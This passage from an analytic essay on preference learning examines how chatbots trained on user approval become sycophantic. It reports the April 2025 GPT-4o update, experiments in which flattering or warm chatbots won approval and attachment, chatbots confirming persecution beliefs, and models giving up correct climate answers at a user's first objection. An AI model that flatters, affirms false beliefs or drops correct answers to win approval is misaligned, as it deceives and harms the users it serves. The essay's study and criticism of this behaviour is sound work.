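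Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with exactly the same numbers. Diana is lying tired on the sofa, scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she hates being nudged, but once she has some energy she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the recommender should leave Bob alone. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no general formula that uses only the rewards and the way they change can give both answers. Norman and Norma disagreed over salience and utility for the same reason, because nobody can tell from the numbers alone what they represent.

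The examples are deliberately simple, and they show that such failures can happen but not how often. The totals also assume that 100 means the same to both Bobs, which we can't establish from his behaviour. A company that counts clicks makes that assumption without noticing, because it gives a believer's click the same weight as any other.

### Asking, explaining and correcting

Learning systems don't have to rely on behaviour alone, because people can say what they want, explain why they did something and object when a system gets it wrong. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) tested part of this on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, by asking people to forecast how they would rate films they hadn't seen. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of recommender systems. Ratings are an imperfect standard, since people rate the same film differently on different occasions and shift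 their ratings towards any prediction they are shown. Still, the result suggests that people know things about their own tastes that their viewing history doesn't contain.

People may need help putting their objectives into words. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues have a language model interview the user with open-ended questions, because people find it hard to describe vague preferences or foresee awkward cases unprompted. A viewer might say she likes long videos, and mention only when asked that she doesn't want them after ten at night.

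Strictly speaking, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when we ask people what they want, because what a person says is also behaviour. Some pair of objectives and decision process will always fit in which she wants the opposite of what she says and misreports it every time. But we already assume in every conversation that people mostly mean what they say. That is much easier to accept than the assumption that whatever someone does most often at eleven at night is what she prefers. People can also say things that clicks can't show, such as that they had lost track of the time.

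Stated preferences help less when a person changes her mind. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Both instructions are clear and sincere, but the assistant has to disobey one.

### Whether preferences should be the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that much of this difficulty comes from treating preferences as the target. They call this approach *preferentist*. It holds that an AI system serves one person by maximising the satisfaction of her preferences, and many people by maximising the satisfaction of their combined preferences. It also holds that people roughly maximise a utility function, and that a rational agent should.

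Some critics object that a preference contains too little information to represent a value. Someone who chooses a documentary over a comedy might do so from curiosity, duty or a wish to impress her children, and a higher score for the documentary doesn't show which. Some values may also have no common scale, a difficulty much like that of Thoma's cafeteria customer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) extends the objection to training language models on people's choices between answers, pointing out that current methods treat preferences as fixed and the same for everyone.

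Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate. These standards could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's because they consider what each system is for, which the table of rewards leaves out. People expect a personal trainer to push them a little when they would rather stay on the sofa, but they don't expect a video service to convert them to a conspiracy theory.

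Defenders of preferences can rightly answer that standards have to come from somewhere, and that people will negotiate for the ones they prefer. But a person can endorse a rule for trainers without anyone deciding which of her moods reflects her real preferences. Role-based standards are harder to set where roles are new. Librarians and doctors have had a long time to work out what they owe the people they serve, but nobody has settled what a company owes the tired viewers of its video feed, and the company has a large stake in the answer.

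## Do chatbots trained on user approval repeat the problem?

Unlike a video app, which picks from existing clips, a chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its own answers, and its developer can train it to write answers that people approve of. Approval at least reflects an opinion about the answer, so it seems like better evidence than watch time. But someone who asks for advice usually forms that opinion before following it.

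*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains ChatGPT. The company uses reinforcement learning with several *reward signals*, which score the model's responses. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether people like it. Developers often get the second kind of score from a *preference model*, trained by reward modelling to predict which answers people would pick.

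### What counts as approval

Paid raters' comparisons come closest to the choices in Samuelson's theory. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks one, so the developer knows exactly which options she had. But she is choosing for someone else. If a user asks whether to leave her husband, the rater won't have to live with the answer and will probably never hear how things turned out. Hausman and McPherson's first condition, that people choose for their own benefit, therefore fails. This may sometimes make the rater a better judge than the user, whom the answer may flatter.

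A user who presses thumbs-up is judging an answer to her own question, but she hasn't chosen it over another answer, because she saw only one. She could approve it, disapprove of it or leave it unrated. A thumbs-up is therefore more like a survey response than a purchase. Some developers also ask users which of two answers is better. This combines a known set of options with a question the user cares about.

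Conversation length resembles watch time, except that a chatbot has no autoplay, so the user has to write something to continue. Each message is deliberate, but someone who sends nine may still not have a spreadsheet formula that works, just as a viewer may need five videos to learn how to mend a puncture. Returning is a choice about whether to use the chatbot at all, so it is weak evidence about any single answer.

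A developer can train a model on these signals or use them to decide which trained version to release. OpenAI's small A/B tests compare versions on thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". A company that kept releasing whichever version brought more people back could end up with a chatbot that maximises return visits, even if it never trained on them.

### The update of April 2025

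On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. It was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

The update combined several changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory of its users and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thinks users' ratings probably made matters worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

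A new signal can have this effect without anyone touching the old one. Suppose a man asks what ChatGPT thinks of his business plan, which is bad. The main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings score them 5 and 9. The numbers are invented:

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

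At 50 per cent, the main signal favours honesty as strongly as it ever did, but training now rewards flattery.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said each change had looked beneficial on its own. The episode therefore doesn't prove that the ratings alone were to blame.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released it. Anyone who thinks companies should defer to what people like would have done the same. OpenAI later described this as "the wrong call" and said that interpreting feedback correctly was its responsibility.

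The company then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to let volunteers try some updates first. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the blog post *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, doubted that anyone understands all the ways thumbs-up data can go wrong, and thought including it at all was risky. Measuring long-term satisfaction should expose flattery that people come to regret, but it won't detect flattery they still believe.

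### The adviser who takes your side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how flattering advice affects people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either sided with the poster or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

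The table shows how average ratings differed between people who got the sycophantic AI and people who got the other one:

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they thought they were | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

People preferred the adviser that left them less willing to apologise. However, the alternative was a chatbot instructed to say they were in the wrong, which few people would like. A neutral adviser might have done better. In the second experiment, the researchers also deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, so some participants who became more certain they were right may well have been right.

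Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes the version of this research published in *Science*, which had more than 2,400 participants. These participants, too, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more likely to return to it. They also rated both kinds of chatbot as equally objective. That bears on whether their approval should count, because Bernheim's test is whether a person understood what she was choosing. Someone who hears her own opinion repeated and takes it for an impartial second opinion has misunderstood what she chose, as Norma did with her box of pears.

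Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean blog post, describes another experiment, published by Hall and Hart in *Computers in Human Behavior*. They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The default chatbot had similar effects to the validating one, so ordinary users may be getting something close to the agreeable version without asking for it.

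Lee doesn't report the size of these differences, and notes that the study measured how much people felt they had learned, not whether they made better decisions. Still, a hedonist has some reason to prefer the chatbot that was more enjoyable to talk to, while an objective-list theorist who values knowledge has some reason to prefer the one people felt they learned more from. A developer who trains on enjoyment is applying the hedonist's standard, but only to how people feel during the conversation.

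Each person in these experiments used only one chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Most engagement data does not record deliberate choices like this, made after trying each option. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected if people had picked at random. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

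Most of the users wanted company more than advice, and they seem to have known it. But 45 per cent did not choose the sycophantic chatbot, and a developer who used these votes to train a single chatbot for everyone would give them a sycophantic one too.

Comparing agreeable chatbots only with hostile ones may also overstate how popular agreement is. The 2026 study *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* compared an agreeing, an opposing and a balanced chatbot. Participants gave the balanced one an average trust score of 5.49, the agreeing one 5.17 and the opposing one 4.56. The opposing chatbot scored lower than each of the others by a statistically significant margin. If the same holds for personal advice, a developer could make a chatbot less sycophantic without losing users' trust, as long as the chatbot didn't become argumentative.

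### Liking less and wanting more

Testing whether people tire of flattery takes longer than an afternoon. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an openly available model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and seemingly eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned each person one of them. The warm versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences of their own.

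After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the warm versions less engaging than they had at first and the cold ones more so. They rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful all month.

Attachment, however, increased. People with a warm version felt sadder when their conversations ended than people with a cold one, by 6 points on average. The difference grew over the month, though much of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Psychologists distinguish *liking* something from *wanting* it, and 23 per cent of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead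 of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern.

Right after a conversation, the warm versions improved people's mood slightly more, but this advantage faded with time. After a month, they had made no detectable difference to loneliness, anxiety, depression or general well-being.

These results suggest that the choice of question matters a lot. A developer who asked people on the first day how engaging the chatbot was would release a warm version and overestimate how much they would like it later, while asking how helpful it was would give no reason to prefer the warm version. Return visits might not correct the overestimate, because people can still want to use a chatbot after they have come to like it less.

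### What users rate highly

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really hers, or act against her values. They call this *disempowerment potential*. In some conversations Claude confirmed stories of persecution. In others it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word, and told them how many hours to wait first. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind occurring in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

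The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The most informative cases are those in which the harm seemed to have already happened. Approval was above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in a way that didn't fit their values. Many of the latter conversations contained signs of regret, such as "it wasn't me". Users can therefore give a thumbs-down for harm they notice, but someone who has just become convinced that her neighbours are spying on her has no complaint to make and may be grateful, like Bob after he came to believe the conspiracy theories.

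These data are limited because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. People who rate conversations may also be unlike other users. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else, in which case some of these users got what they wanted.

They also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude wrote 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite a disempowering reply, and the preference model picked the best from samples of different sizes. With larger samples, it should have picked more disempowering answers if it favoured them and fewer if it opposed them, but the proportion hardly changed. The preference model didn't share the leaning towards such answers found in users' ratings, but training a chatbot on its scores wouldn't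 remove the problem either.

### What developers say they are aiming for

Few developers would say they aim for longer conversations. OpenAI says that its reward signals take into account whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its guidelines and whether users like them, "and so on", which leaves room for other signals. Sharma and colleagues report that developers now often also train models on examples generated from written principles, although human feedback remains central.

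A product team's goals can differ from the company's. In June 2026, 404 Media published a leaked memo in which a Microsoft vice-president said the team's goal was to "make people addicted" to Scout, a new AI assistant. *Should AI Be Addictive?* (Battelle, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then wrote that this was "absolutely a non goal". Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, said the company wanted to give people "more time back", not more screen time.

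Outsiders can at least check Shaw's version, because if Scout saves people time, they should finish the same work sooner. A team that celebrated longer sessions would be pursuing a different goal. It would also help to know what the team's bonuses depend on. Battelle notes that OpenAI is building an advertising business modelled largely on Meta's. Selling adverts gives a company a reason to keep people talking, whereas a company that lives on subscriptions earns the same from a short conversation as from a long one.

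A company's stated preferences can also differ from those its actions reveal. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update.

### Help that can be checked

There is still a good case for listening to users. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users can easily judge much of what they ask a chatbot for. If a user asks for a spreadsheet formula and it works, their thumbs-up is strong evidence that the answer helped. Developers may not even need a user's opinion of a program, because they can check whether it passes its tests. Engineers who rank videos have no comparable test for a cookery clip.

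Training on correctness only helps if the chatbot sticks to the correct answer when the user objects. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London, for which researchers challenged correct answers that 15 models had given to questions about climate change. All 15 gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection.

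An answer can be correct and earn a thumbs-up, yet still leave the user worse off in other ways. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People did better while they had an AI to help them. But when they lost that help after about ten minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

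Whether this is a loss depends on what the person was trying to do. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone with satellite navigation loses little by forgetting how to steer by the stars. Similarly, a woman who needs one sum for her tax return loses little by not learning how to work it out. Her daughter, who has a maths exam in June, does need to learn, but the two could give the same answer the same rating.

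### Choosing comfort

Some people have reasons to want a chatbot to take their side. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of how LGBTQ+ people use chatbots for advice on health and relationships, some participants complained of "pandering", but others valued having somewhere to vent. One said that affirmation about being a trans man was hard to find and that looking for it could turn up transphobia even among LGBTQ people. Being challenged by a chatbot can also hurt. A participant in *Polite But Boring?* (2026) felt so shamed by a chatbot's response that they said they would probably not eat after reading it.

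Wanting kindness does not seem to be a mistake. But a woman who opens a chatbot because she has had a horrible day, knowing it will agree with her, makes an informed choice under Bernheim's test only if she also understands what the comfort does to her. Dan Jurafsky, senior author on the *Science* study, told Stanford that users know chatbots flatter them but don't know that the flattery is making them more self-centred and dogmatic. If he is right, many users misjudge the effects of their choice, like the viewer who watches past her limit, sure that she'll be fine tomorrow.

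Comforting answers may also contain more errors. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer, and the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) reports that the warm versions made significantly more factual errors and agreed more often with false beliefs. The user's decisions also affect people who aren't asked to rate the conversation. If she decides not to apologise to her sister, for example, the sister is harmed too.

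Developers can adjust how agreeable a chatbot is. Lee describes a test with simulated users in which an instruction not to reinforce beliefs just to please people cut answers that affirmed delusions by 74 per cent. Kirk and colleagues note that some companies already let users choose between a warmer and a more businesslike personality. A user could therefore ask, when calm, for a chatbot that argues with her. A few days later, after a row with her sister, she may give its first objection a thumbs-down. The developer then has the same problem as the video company with the twenty-minute timer, and has to decide whether to train on her request or her rating.
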